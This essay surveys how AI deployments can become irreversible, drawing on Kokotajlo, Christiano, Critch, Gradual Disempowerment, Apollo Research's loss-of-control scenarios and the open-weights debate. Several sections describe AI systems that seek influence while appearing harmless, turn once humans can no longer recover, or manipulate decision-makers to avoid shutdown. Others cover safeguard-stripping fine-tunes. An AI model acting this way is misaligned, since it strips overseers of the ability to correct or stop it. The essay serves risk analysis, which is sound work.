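# AI deployments that cannot be undone, and the problem of recognising them too late

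## What makes a deployment irrecoverable

Companies, governments and private users deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems in steps, and they can reverse most steps by withdrawing a faulty system, restoring an older one or returning the work to people. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, argue that a society could lose this ability years before any visible disaster, through decisions that each looked reasonable at the time. If so, the people who approve a deployment may have their last good chance to object well before there is any damage to cite as evidence.

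In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a regional electricity operator hands the balancing of supply and demand to an AI system, which does the job more cheaply than sixty human dispatchers. Five years later, six dispatchers remain. Engineers then discover that the system has been favouring certain suppliers, which raises prices and which nobody asked it to do. One command would stop the system within seconds, but the operator would then face about five months of rolling blackouts while it hired and trained people. The directors leave the system running, and the case for doing so gets stronger each year as more of the old dispatchers retire.

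### The basic terms

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whether inside or outside the company that built it. The operator's system is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Some authors call this "unaligned". A step is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state afterwards, whether or not the step does any harm. An irrecoverable outcome is a bad course of events that people can no longer correct by any means they have and would use. This includes cases like that of the directors, who have a working switch but will not use it.

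Irreversible steps and irrecoverable outcomes often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose a company publishes the trained parameters, or weights, of a small model that reads handwritten addresses on parcels. Strangers copy the file, and the company can never recall the copies. The release is irreversible, but nothing bad follows from it. At the electricity operator, the outcome was irrecoverable even though no single step was irreversible. The directors could have made up for any single dismissal by hiring a replacement, but together the steps set a course that nobody in charge would correct.

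An outcome can be irrecoverable even if people survive it. The review *Extinction of the human species* follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining *existential risk* to include both extinction and any other permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which survivors never recover. An irrecoverable outcome can also occur without a misaligned system. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that humans could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operators' goals.

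### The date that matters

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He argued that this is the date to plan by, rather than the milestones forecasters usually try to date, such as the first AI that outperforms people at most work or the day AI systems hold political power.

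He had career planning in mind. Imagine someone who starts a long course of training that will make her useful in year eight. She expects AI systems to take power in year twelve, so she seems to have four years in hand. If people like her lose their influence in year six, she arrives two years too late, although no AI will be in charge of anything for another four. (The years are invented; the reasoning is Kokotajlo's.)

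Kokotajlo argues from three imagined situations. In one, a developer has built and contained an agent, an AI that carries out long tasks on its own, with superhuman abilities that nobody knows how to align. Other groups will soon build and deploy their own, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. The developer's only defence will be its own unaligned system. Conquest might still take years, but Kokotajlo considers the outcome already settled.

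He then describes a world with no such agent, in which many weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. They also make so much money that there is too much political opposition to slowing development or keeping AI out of positions of power. People who see the danger wish they had built a political movement earlier, when resistance was lower.

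In the remaining situation, AI is good at little except persuasion. Persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no one can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously, because the factions with the most money and data hold everyone's attention. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the people working on AI risk no longer function as a community or have become worse at finding the truth.

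People lack technical knowledge and time in the first case, political strength in the second, and the capacity to think and argue together in the third. A safety test on a single model would catch at most the contained agent. But the cases are thought experiments, and they show only that the loss of influence and the takeover can happen at different times. They don't show how far apart the two would be, or how likely any of this is.

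Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same thought about existential risk in general. Ord compares it to climate change, whose effects arrive so late that a society could pass the point of no return long before it felt the worst of them. He advises focusing on when action is possible rather than when the event occurs. Near the end of the essay, Kokotajlo also allows that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun.

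Later writers distinguished a hard point of no return from a soft one. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent people from switching them off. The soft point comes when people no longer want to switch them off, because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, relations between states or their users' romantic lives. These writers consider the soft point roughly as final as the hard one and quite likely to come first, and they think people who worry about AI takeover give it too little attention.

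The electricity operator has passed a soft point but is far from a hard one. A much milder case actually happened in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew the older GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it. OpenAI kept full technical control throughout and gave up little by yielding, so the episode is evidence only that users can make a company reluctant to withdraw a system.

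The two points may also be harder to separate than their names suggest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects experts' published views on how people might lose control of AI that far surpasses them. One way is reliance, where systems become so embedded in infrastructure that people are hesitant or unable to shut them down, above all in military and other competitive settings, where anyone who holds back fears falling behind. Another is manipulation, where a system makes itself indispensable to the people who decide about shutdowns, or deliberately embeds itself in power grids. If a system persuades everyone in charge not to shut it down, the effect in practice is the same as if it had disabled the switch.

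The idea of a soft point of no return has its own weakness, because lost political will can return. A government with no wish to restrain AI this year might acquire one after a collapse in the job market brings an anti-AI party to power, and it seems odd to call a condition irreversible if an election could end it. Defenders of the idea answer that the soft point comes later, when dependence and capture are so deep that no independent will to govern the systems remains. This answers the objection but makes the concept hard to apply, because an observer cannot easily tell whether the loss of will is temporary or permanent.

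### No return for whom, and by what means

The main objection to Kokotajlo's essay is that a point of no return isn't a fact about the world until someone specifies which interventions are available.

The critic's illustration is a falling ball. Drop a ball with a mass of 1 kg and ask when it becomes too late to stop it from hitting the ground. The question has no answer yet. Now add that the only means of stopping it is a net, and that the net breaks if the ball's momentum exceeds some limit *P*. Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so after *t* seconds its momentum is 9.8 × *t* (in kilogram-metres per second), and the last moment at which the net will hold is

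*t* = *P* / 9.8 seconds.

If a net can catch a dropped ball only at speeds up to 9.8 metres per second, the point of no return comes after one second. With a net that has twice that limit, it comes after two seconds, even though the ball and the fall are the same. So nobody can work out the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy, because the point depends partly on the net's strength.

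The critic adds that people probably lose influence over something as complicated as the development of AI gradually, with no clear cutoff. A pessimist could say that humanity lost some when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. It would be surprising, and would need explaining, if all these losses were concentrated in one identifiable event. A historian could record the date of a takeover, because it would be a physical event, but the date on which it became unavoidable depends on which alternatives the historian chooses to imagine. The critic complains that Kokotajlo's title presents the two dates as if they were the same sort of thing, and that gradual loss gets only a single paragraph at the end of the piece.

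Kokotajlo accepted most of this but denied that he had made the mistake. He replied that his definition refers to a "we", a group of people who have some influence now that could shrink drastically. He measures the loss against the group's current influence, so the point of no return comes when most of that is gone, however much it lost before. He offered to describe the single date as a simplified model if he revised the essay.

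Naming a group answers the objection about Wiener and 1960, but it leaves open what means the group can use to prevent the outcome. If any conceivable means counts, humanity never passes a point of no return, because someone could always type out the program of a perfectly safe superintelligence. Nobody knows how to do that, so a usable definition has to count only the means that the group really has.

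From here on, *point of no return* means the time after which a given group, with given means, can no longer prevent the bad outcome. One deployment can have several such points. The directors of the electricity operator may have passed theirs in the third year, when too few dispatchers were left to run the grid by hand. A national regulator with the power to make neighbouring operators lend their staff would still have had time. Because the point depends on the means, people can postpone it. If the directors had kept twenty dispatchers in practice, they would have reached theirs years later. If influence declines gradually, the date marks a threshold that somebody chose, but it is still useful for deciding when to act, like the blood pressure at which a doctor chooses to start treatment.

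### Forecasts that separate the sealing from the harm

Most published odds of an AI catastrophe don't specify when it would become unavoidable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives several of the best known: Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize, puts the chance of human extinction at 10–20%, Elon Musk puts it at up to 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Andrew Critch and David Dalrymple have separately estimated when the outcome would become unavoidable and when the harm itself would occur, and put the two at different times. These are all personal estimates, because there is no scientific way to determine such odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. People who speak of "doom" may also mean different things by it, such as extinction, the collapse of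 civilisation or a loss of control over society.

Critch, who works on AI risk at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded a healthcare company, published his forecast in October 2024 in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (roughly the ability to do most of what people can do) and die out as a result. That included a 28% chance that developments in AI would "seal our fate" before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.

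Critch added 50% for a slower path, in which people hand over the economy industry by industry, a minority of them willingly, until machines can sustain an economy without humans. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. The two figures sum to 85%. In the discussion under the parallel version, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he wrote that extinction can "become inevitable" well before it is complete, and that after a loss of control people would have no way to avert it.

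Critch's 28% estimate depends heavily on his 80% confidence that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029, so anyone who expects it later would need to shift the dates accordingly. A good objection to the slower path, raised in the same discussion, is that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, so agreeing that extinction was coming would be harder than finding the will to stop. Critch asked readers to treat his numbers as a conditional forecast, and to change them if they could.

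Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British government-funded programme on safe AI, made the same distinction in a social media post that Amadori and colleagues quote. He thought an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or AI systems that exploit people's psychology, was 1–5 years away, and extinction 10–20 years away.

He has since become far more hopeful. In January 2026, in Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue under his pen name, he put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still called unacceptable. He argued that systems trained on the whole of human writing now understood human values and could reflect on themselves well enough that further improvement would probably lead somewhere good. By July, in *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview for The Cognitive Revolution, his estimate was below 5%, down from 70-something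 percent in 2022 according to the programme's introduction. The basis for so large a change is thin, because much of his evidence comes from his own conversations with successive models, and he admits that he cannot pass it on to anyone else.

After the revision, he still expects people to lose power. In the interview he called the gradual disempowerment of biological humans, their loss of influence as AI takes their place, "100% inevitable" over the coming century and not necessarily bad. So he foresees an irreversible change without an irrecoverable outcome. Duvenaud, who worries about much the same process, sees a 70–80% chance that it and other developments will destroy much of what humanity values by 2100. The two men differ partly because they disagree about what would be worth keeping, which better forecasting would not resolve.

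Dalrymple also thinks one point of no return has already passed. He believes the United States and China can no longer reach an agreement to slow the most advanced AI, because alignment has gone well enough that each side now fears secret cheating by the other more than it fears its own systems. He still considers a narrower agreement feasible, under which both countries would stop publishing the weights of their most capable models and offer them only with filters against misuse.

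## How a series of reasonable deployments can remove the way back

Critch and Dalrymple give dates for a loss of control, but the dates don't explain why people would keep deploying AI systems while they could still stop. Four accounts published between 2019 and 2025 offer explanations. They differ on what goes wrong inside the systems, and in two of them every system may be doing roughly what its owner asked. All four describe events that haven't happened, partly as stories, so their value depends on whether each step would plausibly lead to the next.

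### Systems that optimise what people can measure

Paul Christiano, who formerly ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, begins *What failure looks like* (2019) by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Bob can't use trial and error to decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because he has no quick way to measure whether hechose correctly. Machine learning tests huge numbers of strategies against a score, so it helps the campaign much more than it helps Bob. Similarly, it is better at lowering reported crime than at preventing crime.

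Each deployment therefore improves the measure people judge it by, which gives them a reason for the next one. Over time, the measure stops reflecting the real goal. For example, complaints about the police fall because the system hides failures or discourages people from complaining. For a while, people notice this, choose better measures and forbid the worst methods. But as the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer work out these corrections themselves, so they hand that job to AI systems too, which again pursue something measurable. Christiano expects large attempts at reform to end up working against millions of systems with simple goals.

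The problem is hard to see because much of the improvement is real. People get richer for a while, and the forces that take control away from them look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Well-informed people would disagree in good faith about whether things were going badly. A state that slowed down would fall behind in wealth and military strength. Christiano thinks most people may never agree that society has gone off course.

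The darker second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence for their own ends. Developers keep whichever systems score well in training, and a system that wanted influence would score well because good scores are a way to get it. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. But developers build a capable system by making many small changes to less capable ones, and those changes may settle it on roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have it.

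Influence-seeking systems would at first make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail openly, as when an automated company takes money and disappears, and people would deal with it. Christiano points out that if people stop every failure while it is small, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify an expensive response. Meanwhile, automation would continue until people could not recover from many automated systems failing together, which he calls a "correlated automation failure".

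Society can no longer reverse course at that level of automation, and it may reach that level without any visible sign. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery first becomes impossible when society is already under strain. A few systems fail under the shock, which makes conditions more unusual for the others and causes them to fail too. Influence-seeking systems would also change their behaviour at this point, because they would gain more from controlling what follows the breakdown than from cooperating with existing institutions. He also describes a quiet version, in which military leaders give an order that has no effect, and then find that their emergency response has no effect either.

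The change of behaviour is the most demanding step because it requires systems that seek influence, pass every test before the change, and can judge roughly when people have lost the ability to recover. A correlated failure requires only a fault that many systems share, although people would then at least be repairing machines that weren't working against them.

In 2021 Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, asked Christiano why people couldn't just take the work back. Christiano answered that if nothing else does the work nearly as efficiently, people have no good way to opt out, and getting everyone to do so together may be very hard. Also, by the time people are sure that things are going badly, the systems may control the means of giving the work to anyone else. He imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability. An employer can dismiss a dishonest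 employee because the rest of the staff still follow instructions, but in this world almost everyone who would have to carry out the dismissal is an AI system that opposes it.

Christiano didn't expect much of a fight. His default picture was a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees no results, and never finds out whom to hold responsible. That person is worse off than the directors of the electricity operator, who still had a working switch.

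### Firms that trade with one another

Critch described an early version of his slower path in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" here means involving many powerful actors. He wanted to show that humanity could die out without any single person, company or AI system causing it.

In Critch's main story, software companies sell an assistant that studies a firm's cash flow, working methods and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can leave nearly all their work to it, and firms that keep human managers start to fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest, so they trade more and more with each other, at first in materials, property, construction and utilities. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them. Eventually the group, which Critch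 calls the "production web", can operate without any input from outside. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers have received generous retirement packages.

Consumers receive cheap and plentiful goods. Because banks are too slow for them, the automated firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Courts judge competition cases by harm to consumers, so nobody can build a case while consumers are doing very well. Even the firms' own board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people are certain that the firms aren't serving them, the firms' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs, and no one can stop them. The firms no longer have a reason to keep anyone content, and they gradually use up the farmland,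 water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and regulators demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments don't, because they find it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In the fastest version, factories are building more factories early in the second year.

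The ending stays the same because competition pushes the world back toward it whenever someone deviates. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. A firm that refuses to deploy the assistant loses business to one that deploys it, and the web forms anyway. He therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down individual systems won't be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

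Critch doesn't say when reversal becomes impossible in his story, but the most likely moment is when the production web stops needing anything from outside, well before most people become alarmed. Until then, workers can strike, suppliers can refuse to sell and customers can boycott. After that, only force would work, and it would harm more people as more of them come to live off what the web produces.

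### Whether aligned firms would still serve their owners

Critics of the essay asked why these firms would stop benefiting their shareholders. A firm whose AI systems did what its owners wanted could automate fully, trade at top speed and still give them the proceeds on request. Competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but it doesn't determine what anyone does with the results. If oxygen were running short, an aligned chief executive would work as hard to secure it as to build factories, and would tell the board what was happening.

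One critic added that firms could look after people at very little cost to their competitive position. In the critic's example, owners save and reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one owner saves only 95% and consumes the rest. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, this owner's share of it has changed by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

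The owner has lost about 30% of that share over an enormous expansion, though the critic's own rough figure was a half. Another critic expected the few governments that could force a slowdown to agree on one, provided their AI advisers warned them honestly.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, an AI chief executive starts out meeting regularly with its board, which corrects its course. The board sees that the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes all the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. They all drift towards something none of them wanted, even though every AI obeys its board and every board consents. His critics answered that an AI that keeps its board happy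 at each decision while moving away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

Part of this disagreement is about terminology, and the rest is about how much speed a firm loses if it consults people often enough to stay on course. If the loss is small, the critics are right and the web will serve its owners, but if it is large and grows as rivals get faster, the failure Critch describes could happen even with obedient systems. Firms like those in his story don't exist yet, so nobody can measure the loss directly. In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity will die out this century as two or more cultures, racing each other, give up control step by step.

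The objection is also limited, because a company that faithfully serves its shareholders serves only people who own shares. Everyone else would have to rely on governments to pass on some of the wealth.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why governments and markets serve ordinary people at all. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the paper gives more weight to the fact that the institutions have never been able to function without people. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen governments or markets work without it.

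A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns a wage too. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and their wishes no longer drive demand. Similarly, a government needs taxpayers, and it needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Harmful ideologies have also had a limit, because a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such a movement going without followers.

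As in Critch's account, competition between firms and between states drives each new deployment. Kulveit and colleagues add that if people think AI will soon take over a profession, fewer of them train for it and fewer employers pay for training. The supply of skilled people then shrinks before the AI arrives, which makes the AI more necessary when it does.

The results could look excellent for a long time. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a "relative" form of disempowerment in which people are wealthy, crime is low, public services are efficient and elections continue, but human choices have less and less effect on where society is heading. In the "absolute" form, people struggle to obtain even basic goods because AI systems can outbid them for land and energy. Neither form requires an AI to plot against anyone.

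One institution cannot easily rescue another when both are under the same pressure. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now live off the state instead of funding it, so they lose power over the government and it gains power over them. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue, similarly answer less to their citizens. If the state instead regulates AI-made culture to protect the public, it gains power over what the public hears. If citizens get more direct power over the state, the state becomes more exposed to any changes AI has made to the culture.

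This is the most original part of the argument, but its evidence is mostly analogy. The experience of rentier states suggests that governments become less accountable when they don't need taxpayers, but it doesn't show that a country with long-established courts and elections would lose them once AI supplied the government's revenue.

*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't identify a threshold after which recovery is impossible. Its reasoning suggests that the threshold would come when people turn to one institution to repair another and find that none of them depends on people any longer. An automated security service that could foresee and prevent every protest would remove protest as a last resort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have also permanently lost every realistic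 means of restoring it. Dependence on AI need not lead that far. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains the loss of influence in more detail than the loss of the means to restore it.

Other work extends or questions this account. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, the drift could begin while people still hold the jobs, and it wouldn't show up in employment figures. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It offers social media as proof, but cites only one work, from 2014, for its claim that recommendation algorithms have shifted elections.

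According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), small losses of control in the armed forces may go undetected until people have ceded authority, and researchers still lack a formal framework to define the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They do, but a long pause would stop the process only if it came before AI could replace most human work.

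### Vulnerability that waits for a malfunction

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, set out to give policymakers a usable definition of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then sorted outcomes by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

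This produced three degrees. A *Deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The scale is logarithmic:

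score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, and $550 trillion, which stands for the worst case, scores 100.

Persistence is a more useful measure than severity for judging whether a deployment can be reversed, but the method measures it poorly. Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both, so each scenario's two scores are identical. The scale therefore can't distinguish a mild fault that nobody could ever undo from a terrible one that ended within a day. Stix and colleagues list such cases among their questions for future research. They also leave out human disempowerment, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, because it is so uncertain.

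One account of how control is lost centres on a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could obtain by itself, enough resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. Owners have economic and strategic reasons to give better systems wider access and more sensitive work, so even those who begin carefully will tend to relax their limits. A system might also get round the limits by itself.

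A malfunction sets it off. This may be misalignment or what the authors call a "pure malfunction", an error in a system with no wrong goal. Their example is a rare string of characters that users found in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When someone asked what the string referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead.

Nothing bad happens before the malfunction. The system may be accumulating resources, or the safeguards may be holding it back, and people may not know which. During this time they can still, in principle, withdraw its access. After the malfunction, they can contain a bounded loss only by sacrificing something, and they can't do anything about a strict loss.

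### Whether a small yearly risk is enough

Stix and colleagues speculate that, once society is vulnerable, most pathways would eventually end in loss of control. These pathways are branches in a diagram, and they give no probabilities for them, so the claim doesn't show that loss of control is the more likely outcome.

The paper defines society as vulnerable only if a malfunction would be enough to cause loss of control, so the remaining question is whether one will occur. The paper argues that no one can rule out malfunctions in advance over a system's whole service life, and that every change to the system or its surroundings brings another chance of one. That is reasonable, but most malfunctions are harmless, like the one with the odd string. The argument requires a malfunction bad enough to get past every safeguard, and the chance of such a malfunction must stay above some minimum for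 as long as society remains vulnerable.

If the chance is *p* in every year, and the years are independent, then the probability of at least one loss of control within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With an illustrative risk of 1% a year, the chance of the event happening at least once is about 39% over fifty years and 63% over a hundred. With a risk of 0.1% a year, it is about 10% over a hundred years. Even a small yearly risk makes the event almost certain over a long enough period, provided the risk stays constant.

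The yearly risk of losing control need not stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its value every year as safeguards improve. The yearly risks then add up to 10%, and the probability of ever losing control stays just below that, however long society waits. The outcome depends on whether people improve the safeguards, or withdraw the access, faster than new deployments add risk. The authors accept that strong safeguards might hold a vulnerable society in "perennial suspension", though they expect this to be difficult.

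Even if the claim is correct, it doesn't show that the outcome would be irrecoverable. Its "loss of control" includes the bounded kind, from which people do recover. And "eventually" could mean next year or three centuries from now, a difference that matters a great deal to someone deciding about a deployment today.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time for correction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will have time, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. New methods can appear quickly, but they argue that the later stages take decades because firms have to reorganise, much of what workers know isn't written down, and mistakes in important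 work have serious consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals did adopt a more complex tool for detecting sepsis, sold by the company Epic, but it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly depended on cases doctors had already recognised. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious trials. Factories took nearly forty years to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

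If this pattern holds, people will see the early failures while they still do most of the work, and will have time to write rules. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, new curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers. The firms Critch describes would be unable to replace their staff within a few years, and the correlated failure Christiano describes would happen while society could still cope without the machines.

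Narayanan and Kapoor say that the argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because it rests on adoption. Fast adoption would weaken it, especially if organisations began to replace people in high-stakes work instead of assisting them. In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that AI would take between one and five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. As an invented example, suppose that people need three years to notice a fault, agree on a remedy and apply it. An industry that automates over thirty years has time for ten rounds of correction, while one that automates in three has time for only one, and by the end of it hardly anyone is left who can do the work by hand. The usage figures from August 2024 are too old to show which pace is closer to the truth in late 2026.

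Slow adoption also protects less than it seems to. Gradual disempowerment could take decades and still lead to the same outcome, and the electricity operator lost its dispatchers over five uneventful years. Many of the limits on the speed of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are regulations, which Critch's countries give up to attract business. A hospital can stop using a bad sepsis tool as long as its doctors still diagnose sepsis themselves, so the extra years help only if people use them to maintain such skills.

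### The links that all four accounts need

In all four accounts, each further deployment benefits whoever makes it, and anyone who holds back alone loses out. Nothing happens early or clearly enough to change those incentives, either because the benefits are real or because the danger is dormant. Meanwhile, AI systems take on work or gain access that people can't quickly take back. The story of the electricity operator has all these features, although it involves one company and a fault that nobody would call a catastrophe.

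Each of the remaining links appears in only one account. The second half of Christiano's essay depends on systems that seek influence and hide it. The production web depends on automated firms that can supply one another without outside help. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. Only Stix and colleagues require a malfunction as the trigger. A shock speeds up the collapse Christiano describes, but he also describes a collapse without one.

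The objection that AI systems will never seek influence applies to only half of one essay. The objection that aligned firms will look after their owners applies to Critch's argument, but not to the worry about people who own nothing. The objection that adoption will be slow applies most widely, because it challenges the assumption that people will have handed over the work before they can correct the mistakes.

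## What cannot be recalled once a model is in use

Slow adoption gives people time to correct a mistake, but only if withdrawing the faulty system removes it. A developer that withdraws a model stops running it for customers. But copies of the model, the work it has done and later models trained on that work may remain, and the developer may be unable to find them.

### Access through the developer's own computers

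If a company keeps a model's weights private, people can use the model only through a website, an app or a connection from their own software. Every request passes through computers the company controls, so it can refuse some requests, close an account or stop the model for everyone at once. In a recent example from CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts that misused its Claude models, after the disclosure that some use could have supported the development of biological weapons.

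A model is easiest to withdraw when the company runs it on its own servers, although customer complaints can lead the company to bring it back, as happened with GPT-4o. Even after a withdrawal, users keep whatever the model has already given them.

### Published and stolen weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission or knowledge, even after the developer has withdrawn it. So can anyone who has stolen the weights. The thief can also publish them, and the developer may not know about the theft.

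People who have the weights can also alter them. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a fairly small set of new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own documents, but the same method can remove the model's refusals. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that researchers found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the creator of one tool for removing safeguards claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded them 13 million times. These figures are his own, and the downloads may include repeats.

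A developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can work at the right chokepoints. Such controls might keep a model from new users but wouldn't recover the copies people already have.

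### How long one company's restraint lasts

Even if a company keeps its weights private, a similar ability can soon become freely available because other developers publish models that catch up. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the delay with an index that combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than it.

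To allow for uncertainty, the scores were recalculated many times from resampled test results, and an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average delay was four months, or six if the open model's main score had to be higher. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7–11), about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

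Edwards and Emberson warn that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private and leading companies don't always release their best models. In a separate comparison across 17 tests, open models lagged by 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills by 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed significantly below the newest closed models in a joint British and American assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), but The Decoder reported that it set a new high among open models.

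Suppose a company finishes a model in January that can break into well-protected networks, and never publishes the weights. If open models follow at the pace AISI measured, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities between May and August. Withholding the weights would then give defenders four to seven months to repair weaknesses. The Decoder reports that AISI warned that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

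The delay before open models catch up could be longer if the company withholds the model entirely, because Edwards and Emberson count from a model's release and because competitors would have none of its output to learn from. But the measured delays are averages, and open models could acquire a particular skill much sooner.

### The case for publishing weights

A supplier that can withdraw a model also has power over everyone who uses it. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps it even if the supplier goes bankrupt or changes its rules. *Media Monitor* cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights can make an AI system truly its user's property. If a few companies controlled the systems everyone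 relied on, that might be as hard to reverse as any open release.

Defenders need capable models too. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that open models help people find and repair vulnerabilities. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face, which hosts open models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on leading closed models blocked its work as a suspected attack, so it used open models instead.

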